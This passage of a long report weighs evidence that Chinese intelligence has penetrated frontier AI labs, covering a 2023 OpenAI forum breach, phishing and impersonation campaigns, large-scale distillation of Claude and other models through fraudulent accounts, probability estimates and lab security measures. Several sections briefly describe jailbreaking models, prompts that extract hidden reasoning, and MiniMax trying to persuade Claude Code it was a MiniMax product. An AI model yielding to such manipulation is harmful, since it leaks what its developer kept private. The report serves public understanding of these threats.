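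It is also unclear how much the hacker learned. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* repeats the news site TechCrunch's judgment that the theft was minor compared with what the hacker could have reached, such as unreleased models or the company's secret plans. That is true, but a forum where researchers discuss their latest work is a sensible place to look for methods short enough to describe in a message. Nobody has published the contents of those discussions.

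The Blaze also treats this breach as the "major security incident" that Leopold Aschenbrenner mentioned, but if OpenAI's account of the dates is right, the two were separate.

The breach does show that outsiders may hear little about such incidents. OpenAI had told its whole staff, but the news still took more than a year to reach the public.

### SweetSpecter and the false Anthropic employee

The clearest publicly reported attempt by a China-linked group to get into a frontier lab came in May 2024. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails to a few OpenAI employees from someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. An attached file contained malware, called SugarGh0st, that would have let the sender take screenshots, run commands and copy data from the employee's computer. OpenAI calls the group SweetSpecter, while the Gladstone report uses a different name.

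The security firm Proofpoint had described what was probably the same campaign at the time without naming the company. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that the emails went to fewer than 10 people tied to one "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization", and that the hackers spoke Chinese. OpenAI disclosed in October that it had been targeted, according to Fiegerman's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024).

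OpenAI says its existing security controls blocked the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. But it learned of the emails from an outside tip, and the hackers had also written to personal accounts, which OpenAI's filters don't protect. The company contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and says the attempts on their accounts failed, so there is no particular reason to think that any succeeded.

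OpenAI's attribution is fairly cautious. It calls SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary" and does not connect the group to the MSS or the military. The attribution relies partly on a source OpenAI doesn't name. SweetSpecter had previously gone after political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which fits a state's interests better than a criminal's. This is decent evidence for claim 1, that Chinese actors target the labs.

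The same group was also using ChatGPT. OpenAI found and banned accounts that had asked about software vulnerabilities and about attachment names that would get past filters. It judged that the answers gave the hackers nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere.

In February 2026, the group that Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. From July it posed as two former US officials, and invited experts to join an invented policy panel or to help with a Senate report. The group was not trying to get into Anthropic. Stan says that it approached fewer than ten people, and that Proofpoint took this as a sign of interest in how America makes AI policy rather than in stealing technology.

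Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. Such evidence can be strong when it all points the same way, although hackers can share malware and rent the same servers. In any case, impersonating an employee requires only the employee's name, so Anthropic's systems need not have been involved.

| Incident | Target | Suspected actor | What the actor reached | How firm the attribution is |
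|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum breach, early 2023 | OpenAI | A private individual, according to OpenAI | Employees' discussions, with design details | Weak: the company's own conclusion, without the FBI |
| Stolen signing key, 2023 | Microsoft's email customers | Storm-0558, a China-linked group | Email of more than 500 people | Strong: Microsoft and a government panel agreed |
| Phishing, May 2024 | OpenAI staff | SweetSpecter | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Moderate: no Chinese agency identified |
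| Impersonation, from February 2026 | AI policy experts | TA419 | Unclear; it sought email logins | Moderate: malware, servers and targets |

None of these is a confirmed Chinese intrusion into a frontier lab's research systems. The hacker who got into OpenAI had no known link to China, and OpenAI says the group with an apparent link to China did not get in.

### What CrowdStrike's 58% counts

People who think the labs must have suffered more than this can cite CrowdStrike, which said in June 2026 that groups linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector.

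The figure covers the whole sector, in Asia as well as America, for the year to the end of March 2026. CrowdStrike's summaries don't name a frontier lab among the victims. The figure is a share, so it would be the same if Chinese groups had broken into 58 companies out of 100 or 580 out of 1,000. It also leaves out criminals, to whom CrowdStrike attributes 65% of all the attacks on the sector in which a person was actively working inside the victim's systems. CrowdStrike attributes 47% of the state-sponsored ones to a single North Korean group. Chinese groups can therefore account for at most 53% of the remaining 35%, or about 19% of all such attacks.

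CrowdStrike sees inside a great many networks, and few others could produce such an estimate. But it also sells protection against intruders, and its press release ends with a link to a free trial. That doesn't make the figure wrong, though the marketing does seem to have affected the wording. CrowdStrike's blog post calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target" for Chinese groups, an inference from Beijing's goals. The press release's headline drops the "likely" and says that China steals AI capabilities it can't build.

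The 58% figure is good evidence that Chinese hackers are very active against technology companies. To infer from it that they have reached a lab's research servers, one has to assume the labs are about as exposed as the companies CrowdStrike counted. The labs may be more tempting targets but also better defended.

### Why distillation is not penetration

The American government's most detailed public complaints about Chinese AI companies concern distillation, in which a company writes a large number of questions or tasks, sends them to a rival's model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on them, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the saved answer to each question. In the textbook version, the "student" model also learns from the probability that the "teacher" gave to every possible next word. A paying customer usually sees only the finished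 text, which contains less information but is still useful in large amounts.

In a more elaborate version, the teacher grades the student's attempts at a task, and the company trains the student towards whatever earns higher grades. In another, the company asks the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step, so that the student learns a way of working through problems as well as the results.

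Labs often distill their own models. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distill companies' models for research. The American complaint is about companies that distill models on a huge scale, under false names and against the seller's rules, to build a competing product.

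Even then, the distiller is using a service that the lab sells. Buying access under a false name deceives the lab, but it doesn't give the distiller the weights, the training code, the lab's plans or any unreleased models. A company that already had all these would have less need to distill.

Some cases are closer to the line between querying and intrusion. Labs often hide a model's full reasoning from customers. A distiller who uses prompts designed to extract that reasoning takes something the lab meant to keep private, but still gets it through the model's answers. If a hacker used an employee's login to query an unreleased model, that would be an intrusion, even if the queries looked the same as a customer's.

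ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* mentions an incident in April 2026, when Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had shared with only 40 organisations. Using a restricted model is more serious than having an ordinary account, but much less serious than having the weights. ASIS does not mention a Chinese connection.

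### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

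| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request data matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

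MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the 16.5 million exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for under 1%. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by their pattern of hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that other companies saw the same activity in some cases. It published totals and a description of its methods but not the underlying logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also had something to gain, because it supports American limits on chip exports and argued in the same statement that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

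When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This switch isn't evidence of a spy, because the model was already public and MiniMax could have learned of it from the announcement.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026), citing Bloomberg's reading of the memo. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. It also complained about unauthorised resellers. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the same committee, quotes OpenAI's description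 of the methods as "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

The Taipei Times gives no total for the accounts or queries involved, so the scale is hard to compare with Anthropic's figures. OpenAI had already opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to complain, since DeepSeek's free models compete with its paid ones.

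Anthropic issued a threat report in September 2026, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. The article's headline gives a figure of 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. The article also describes Chinese defence researchers using Claude to write military software. They, too, were using the product and had not broken into Anthropic.

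### The White House memo and the September advisory

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He wrote that they were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking" the models, or getting them to break their own rules. He named no companies. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) reports that he also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes him as calling distillation a "fragile" foundation for an AI industry.

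A week before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had described the market that makes this possible. According to ASIS International's summary of the committee's report, Chinese users reach American models through free "relay" software that intercepts requests and reroutes them. People had copied and modified two of these tools about 11,000 times. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao openly offered access to Claude for a fraction of the official price, and the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. The committee called the conduct "state-adjacent", a vague term that does not mean the state runs it. With so many buyers, a lab can't assume that every false account from China belongs to a distiller.

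Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, while Kratsios, who named the company in July, defended "legitimate" distillation as a vital part of open innovation.

The fullest official account came on September 8, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy.

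SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the allegations against each company. Moonshot allegedly used Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work across them. MiniMax tried to persuade Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure for its V3 model misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

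SecureWorld says that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of R1 and V3, but its list of the models DeepSeek distilled includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after both and could only have helped with later versions. The advisory is also not wholly independent of the labs' own complaints, since it includes MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already described in its February statement.

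The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that this was an inference, and that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the work. According to CyberScoop, the agencies' position is that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. If so, the campaigns were not MSS operations but the work of companies competing for customers, which the Chinese state knew about and tolerated.

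### Beijing's replies

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Chinese government has answered each official American accusation.

In April a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American claims "utterly groundless" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In September another spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from technological self-reliance (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

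The commerce ministry went into more detail in its July reply about Moonshot. The introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the reply by the American research centre CSET, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both could be true, but it would be strange to stress how widespread distillation is if the denial were enough.

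By September the ministry was putting most weight on the second. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's spokesperson as calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and accusing Washington of a double standard. The accusation has some merit, since, as CyberScoop notes, the American labs are being sued by authors, artists and media organisations who say the labs trained on their work illegally. But the ministry's argument doesn't address the more specific charge that the accused companies used thousands of false accounts to get around the sellers' rules.

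### Whether the documents mention spies or intruders

In its statement, Anthropic describes access through false accounts, resellers and cloud platforms, and does not allege that anyone spied on the company from within or broke into its systems. Press accounts of OpenAI's memo, Kratsios's memo and the advisory describe the same kinds of access and do not mention a spy or intruder inside a lab either. The routes the agencies list, as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, are the models' programming interfaces, cloud providers and third-party aggregators, all of which sell access to customers.

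Describing both hacking and mass querying as theft can obscure the difference between them. In April, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Kratsios had described foreign entities "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract frontier models. In the passages that other outlets quote, he described people opening false accounts and asking the models large numbers of questions.

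## How far the evidence supports the claim

No public case shows that a Chinese intelligence service has penetrated a frontier lab. The table below compares the main incidents with five claims: (1) Chinese actors target the labs, (2) the labs could not stop a determined state, (3) a lab has suffered a breach, (4) a Chinese service has access now, and (5) China sees essentially everything.

| Case | Frontier lab? | Chinese service shown to be behind it? | What the actor took | Claim it supports |
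|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Yes, Google | No; a judge overturned the espionage verdicts | About 14,000 pages on chips and data centres | 3, but with no spy service |
| OpenAI forum breach, 2023 | Yes | No; OpenAI blamed a private individual | Details of its technology | 3, but with no link to China |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | No, a cloud supplier | China-linked group; agency unknown | Officials' email | 2, by comparison |
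| SweetSpecter emails, 2024 | Yes, OpenAI | Suspected; agency unknown | Nothing, according to OpenAI | 1 |
| Xuechen Li, 2025 | Yes, xAI | No; xAI feared a leak to OpenAI | Files about Grok, xAI alleges | 2 |
| Distillation, 2024–26 | Yes, several | No; US agencies accuse companies | Models' answers | 1, if companies count |
| Mercor breach, 2026 | No, a data supplier | No | Four terabytes of data | 2, indirectly |
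| False Anthropic employee, 2026 | No, policy experts | Suspected; agency unknown | Unclear | None directly |
| Applicants using false identities | Yes, Anthropic | No country named | Unknown | 1, if any were Chinese |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | No; the alleged link is Saudi | Files and photographs, prosecutors allege | 2, and 3 if true |

Mercor sells training data to leading American labs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that much of what hackers took from the company could probably help train advanced models. She did not identify the hackers. Anthropic reported the false applicants in the filing it made before its stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the company as writing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".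 A Chinese agent might apply that way, but so might one of the many North Koreans who take remote jobs at American companies under false names to earn money for their government.

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer at OpenAI, has grown since his arrest. OpenAI said at the time that it had no sign of him taking weights, code or customer data, but by late November prosecutors were alleging that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Both statements could be true, because the files could have been something else, such as confidential business plans. Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official bought his family's plane tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If they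 can prove that a state was directing him, the case will be the best public evidence that a foreign government had a person inside a frontier lab, but that government will be Saudi Arabia's rather than China's.

### From motive and weakness to penetration

Since the cases don't show penetration by China, people who believe in it mostly argue from circumstances. They reason that China wants the labs' secrets, its intelligence services are good at stealing, and the labs are badly defended, so the services must have got in.

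Mahmood (2026) gives one of the fullest versions of the claim in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. He works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He told a House committee that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degree in China, and that China's intelligence law leaves most of them little choice about helping its spies. He also said that spies and hackers make each other more dangerous, because an insider can tell hackers where to look and help hide the evidence.

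Most of Mahmood's premises are sound. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the MSS today would be looking at "frontier model companies", DiMolfetta reported. But Mahmood has much less evidence that anyone has succeeded. His evidence for the theft of weights comes from Gladstone's unnamed insiders. He also said that "an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers" had led to Ding's thefts, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's later ruling.

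Motive, skill and a weak target make success more likely, but spies who have all three still fail. Yanjun Xu of the MSS, for example, was imprisoned in the United States. If these three conditions proved penetration, they would also prove that China has penetrated nearly every American company with valuable technology, and that Russia has penetrated the labs too. Some of that is probably true, but nobody would accept the three conditions as proof that a particular company had been penetrated.

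The argument justifies a fairly high probability, but how high depends on how often Chinese services succeed in recruiting or planting someone. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of being a Chinese source. The chance that the lab has at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92%. If the rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance is about 22%. Most people have no intuition for the difference between these two rates, and no published evidence rules out either.

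The claim that China is inside all of the labs is even more sensitive to the rate. With five labs of this size, the chance that China has a source in every one is about 65% at the higher rate and about 1 in 1,900 at the lower one. If the two rates are equally likely, the chance for all five is about 33%, which is far too low to justify "almost certainly". Multiplying together each lab's average chance of 57% would give only 6%, but that is too low, because if recruiting is easy at one lab, it is probably easy at the others.

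These figures leave out hackers and suppliers, who give China other ways into the labs. They also assume that every employee is equally likely to be recruited, whereas an intelligence service would target useful researchers and administrators. The true chance of penetration could therefore be higher than the assumed rate suggests.

### Why one source does not see everything

A spy in a lab would establish claim 4, but what China learned would depend on where the spy worked. Suppose a lab runs 50 research projects and an ordinary researcher can see two of them. One source would then cover 4% of the projects. If an intelligence service had to place its sources at random, it would need about 57 sources for a 90% chance of seeing any particular project.

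Real labs are less neatly divided, so one person may learn a lot more than that. Toner notes that someone could extract an algorithmic secret from internal documents or a messaging platform. A researcher who can read most of a company's chat channels could follow dozens of projects. The recorder at OpenAI suggests that someone could also learn about work outside their job by recording meetings. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the conference room where the company found the device, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

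The source also has to get the material out undetected. Regularly transferring anything too long to pass on in conversation adds up to a considerable risk. If a source sent files every night and each transfer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing them, the lab would have about a 31% chance of catching them within a year. At 1 in 100, it would be about 97%. Ding's case suggests that the risk per transfer at Google was very low, but he was not sending files every night.

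One well-placed administrator could make most of this reassurance worthless. Somebody has to run the backups, manage staff accounts and maintain the chat system, and that person may be able to read every team's files. Dividing the research into 50 projects does little good if the same person maintains the servers for all 50. An administrator may also be able to alter the logs that would show a large transfer, or know which transfers nobody checks.

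Edward Snowden's case shows how much one insider can take. He was a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency, and the House Intelligence Committee estimated that he removed about 1.5 million documents. The agency vetted its staff and divided its secrets far more strictly than any AI lab is known to. Snowden gave documents to journalists, and nobody has shown that he was working for a foreign service, but a spy in his position could have copied the same files.

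A hacker who stole an administrator's login would have the same advantage, so China wouldn't need many spies to do what claim 5 describes at one company. But the claim involves several companies, and China would need the right person or account at each, along with a way to keep copying without anyone noticing. No public evidence shows that China has this at even one lab.

### What the silence is worth

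If Chinese intelligence had penetrated the labs, somebody might have proved it publicly by now. Nobody has, which should lower our estimate of the probability of penetration at least a little. We can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Let *p* be the probability of penetration before we consider the silence, and let *e* be the chance that a real penetration would have produced public proof by now. Assume that public proof never appears when there is no penetration. The probability after taking the silence into account is then

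*p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)].

Starting from 50%, the estimate falls only to 44% if exposure was 20% likely, but to 17% if it was 80% likely.

| Estimate before considering the silence | If exposure was 20% likely | If exposure was 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

The chance that a single spy would be publicly exposed is probably closer to 20% than to 80%. Someone has to discover the spy, and then someone has to tell the public. If the chance of discovery is 50% and the chance that a discovery is made public is 40%, the chance of exposure is 20%. For it to reach 80%, both chances would have to be about 90%.

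A penetration could easily go undiscovered, since RAND found that advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years. The American government may not have been looking very hard either. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the July hearing that the effort against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place spies in American firms.

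A company that finds a spy has good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement would worry its customers and investors, might bring lawsuits, and would show other attackers which defences had failed. American state laws generally require companies to notify people whose personal data is stolen, but a stolen training method contains none. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for not announcing the 2023 forum breach. Private companies also have fewer duties to inform investors than listed ones, and Anthropic was private until November 2026.

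Intelligence agencies have their own reasons not to expose a spy they have found. An arrest can reveal how they found the spy, and a spy they leave in place can lead them to others. They may also be embarrassed that they took so long to find the spy.

The OpenAI recorder case is evidence against the claim. The company found the device two days after someone installed it, and the Department of Justice announced the arrest less than two weeks later. The FBI director, Kash Patel, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, supplied statements about protecting American technology. The administration was willing to publicise a Saudi suspect and to accuse Chinese companies of distillation by name, so it would surely have liked to announce a Chinese suspect too. But the public sees only the cases that end in an arrest or a leak, so the speed of this announcement doesn't show how many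 suspects the FBI is still watching.

The lack of publicly known cases counts more heavily against the bigger claims. Suppose that five labs each have three Chinese sources, and that each source independently has a 10% chance of being publicly exposed. The chance that at least one of the 15 is exposed is about 79%. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that one lab has one well-hidden spy, but anyone who claims that every lab has many spies has to explain why none has been exposed. A government decision to keep all such cases secret would explain it, but that's an additional assumption.

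### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

People who think silence means little can point to the Manhattan Project, which had guarded sites, censored mail and its own counterintelligence officers. The Soviet Union still had sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviets tested a close copy.

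Others stayed hidden from the public much longer. American codebreakers working on Soviet cables identified Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, by about 1950. The government never charged him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. George Koval, who worked for Soviet military intelligence at project sites in Tennessee and Ohio, became widely known in 2007, when Russia honoured him. Historians identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

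This history makes parts of the case for penetration more believable. Agencies have kept their knowledge of a spy secret for decades to protect a method. Los Alamos had four known spies among a few thousand people, a rate of roughly 1 in 1,000, which is higher than either rate in the example above. Fuchs could also learn about work well beyond his own because the laboratory let its scientists discuss problems across divisions, much as AI labs do.

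The comparison has serious limits. Fuchs and Hall spied largely out of political conviction, at a time when many Western scientists sympathised with communism and the Soviet Union was an ally. Few American AI researchers seem to feel that way about Beijing, although intelligence services can also recruit people with money or threats. Secrets about the bomb kept their value for years, while an AI method may be out of date in months, so a Chinese service would need lasting access.

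The choice of precedent also matters. Germany was at war with the United States and had its own atomic programme, but as far as historians know it never got a source into the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union did, with disastrous results, yet in 1945 the public record contained no proof of spies from either country. The Soviet case therefore shows that penetration can stay secret for years, but we can't use it to determine whether the present lack of public proof conceals penetration of the AI labs.

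### What China's behaviour suggests

The distillation campaigns might be a sign that China's inside access is poor. Chinese companies went to a lot of trouble to query the models through false accounts. A company with the weights could run the model on its own machines instead, so these companies probably did not have current weights for the models they were querying.

It is a much weaker reason to think that Chinese intelligence has no access. An intelligence service doesn't have to give companies what it steals. If the MSS gave a stolen model to several AI firms, hundreds of engineers would soon know about it, and American intelligence might hear of it and start looking for the source. The ministry might prefer to keep the model for its own hackers or give it to the military. It might also have a source who supplies methods and plans but can't reach the weights. A company that knew the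 methods would still need training data, which distillation provides.

A shortage of chips may give even a Chinese company with stolen weights a reason to distill. According to Just Security, a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. Running a very large stolen model millions of times would occupy scarce Chinese chips, whereas queries to Claude run on chips that Anthropic pays for.

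But people who argue that the MSS doesn't share stolen secrets with Chinese AI companies have to give up some of their other arguments. Harris and Harris assume that the Chinese government has passed the labs' algorithmic secrets to China's leading AI companies. If the services keep the secrets to themselves, that assumption is wrong, and the quality of those companies' models can't be evidence of spying.

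Mahmood's testimony has a similar problem. He points out that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, and argues that distillation is more likely than independent innovation to produce such a steady gap. That's plausible, but he also says that insiders believe states regularly steal the labs' weights. A company that received freshly stolen weights would be days or weeks behind, not seven months. The best Chinese models may be secret. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". If he is right, the public gap is weak evidence of what the Chinese state has, so it can't support a claim of theft either.

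Theft may have helped Chinese labs, but publication, hiring and good engineering could produce strong models without it. Some people disagree, and infer that the models are too good to be possible without theft. Toner calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and told the Senate it would be a mistake to assume that their advances rest solely on theft. She also notes that researchers often carry secrets in their heads when they change employers. Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, testified that DeepSeek's core approach was based directly on breakthroughs by American researchers and that its most impressive advances were about eight months behind the leading American models. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own research was publicly available, and that training models was getting cheaper every year across the industry. Even Harris and Harris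 describe the Chinese labs as "genuine contenders, even absent espionage".

### Whether anything could refute the claim

Toner and Fist, who are among the most prominent published sceptics, doubt that theft explains China's progress, but neither argues that the labs are free of Chinese spies. Toner told senators that the companies are vulnerable to both hackers and insiders, and Fist asked Congress for new rules to protect data centres from foreign states. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, rejected one alleged link to the Chinese state and had no reason to consider whether others existed. Outsiders would find it hard to argue that the labs are free of spies, because they can't inspect them.

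Critics can object that this makes the claim impossible to refute. If the FBI finds no Chinese spy, believers can reply that the spies are good at hiding, and if it arrests one, they can say there are many more. If Chinese models resemble American ones, believers can infer copying. If they don't, believers can say the thieves are disguising what they took, which is roughly what Edouard Harris argued.

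Some of the people making the claim have not said what would change their minds, but a lab could test it. The lab could write up a plausible but false training method, store slightly different versions where different teams would find them, and watch for any of them in Chinese research. If one turned up, the lab would have strong evidence of a leak and know which team to investigate. If none did, that would be only weak evidence of safety, since Chinese intelligence might not pass the method on or a Chinese company might not publish it. It would be better evidence if outside investigators searched the lab's computers thoroughly and found nothing, particularly if they also reviewed the administrators' accounts.

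Claim 5 is the easiest to refute. If China sees essentially everything the labs do, its officials and leading companies should rarely be surprised by an American release or waste money on methods the labs already know don't work. A defector or an intercepted conversation could show that they often are surprised. American intelligence agencies may already have such evidence.

The speakers' interests make it harder to rely on what they say. Gladstone sells briefings about the danger, and Marc Andreessen used the supposed penetration to argue for open models. The former officials who testified in July were asking for more counterintelligence work, which former security officials tend to favor. On the other side, a lab that admitted to having a Chinese spy could lose customers, and the Chinese government would deny spying whether or not it had done any.

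The labs have reasons to publicize distillation but not spying. Complaining about distillation makes a company's model sound worth stealing and puts the blame on dishonest customers, while admitting that a spy had worked there for years would make the company look careless. Even if both were common, these incentives would lead to many public reports of distillation and almost none of spies. The companies' statements are therefore weak evidence that distillation is the main way China gets at their technology.

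Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. When Dario Amodei said that thieves "may be succeeding", he was admitting a possible weakness in his own industry, though it also helped his case for government support. Anthropic's statement about applicants with false identities is useful for a similar reason. Anthropic wrote that applicants had already tried this, and investors can sue a company selling shares over a false statement of fact. Many other warnings in such filings are hypothetical, because investors can also sue over a risk that was left out, which gives companies an incentive to list every conceivable one. If some of the applicants were working for China, Anthropic's statement is better evidence for claim 1 than another official's opinion that the labs must be a target.

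## How the companies have responded

Since 2024 the labs have worked harder to keep spies out, mainly by hiring people from American intelligence and limiting what each employee can see. Much of what the public knows about this comes from anonymous newspaper sources. The companies themselves publish less about it, which is partly sensible, because a full description of a lab's defences would help someone planning to get past them.

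### OpenAI

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Constantin reports that Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, took charge of the company's corporate security worldwide in August 2025.

Most accounts of what changed inside OpenAI come from the press. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information and was vetting its staff more thoroughly. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* adds that the company installed fingerprint scanners and airgapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks.

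The Financial Times also described a policy called "information tenting", under which employees may discuss a project only with others inside its "tent". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. The policy reduces what one spy can learn, but it does little about an administrator who can read every tent's files.

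According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The release was a slightly odd trigger, because OpenAI's complaint was that DeepSeek had trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, which fingerprint scanners don't prevent. Perhaps R1 convinced OpenAI's managers that Chinese competitors were close enough to benefit from a stolen method. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

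*OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* (Zafar, 2025), however, relays a story in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider risk team, which tries to stop employees from leaking things like model weights. OpenAI confirmed that it had made changes to the team. It may have been replacing them with people better suited to the job, so the dismissals alone don't show that the company cared less about insider threats.

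In November 2026 the Financial Times returned to the subject. According to Constantin's summary, the newspaper found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separated its private meeting rooms from those that visitors use. OpenAI was much vaguer in its statement to the newspaper, saying that it took protecting its technology, data and people seriously "as a matter of national importance".

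The company also trains staff to recognise a recruitment attempt. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company's briefings use old Russian operations against American diplomats. In one, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to the diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried other women and men. Workers at the top labs also have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. The whiteboard rule suggests that the labs' security teams take Marc Andreessen's example of the bribed cleaner seriously.

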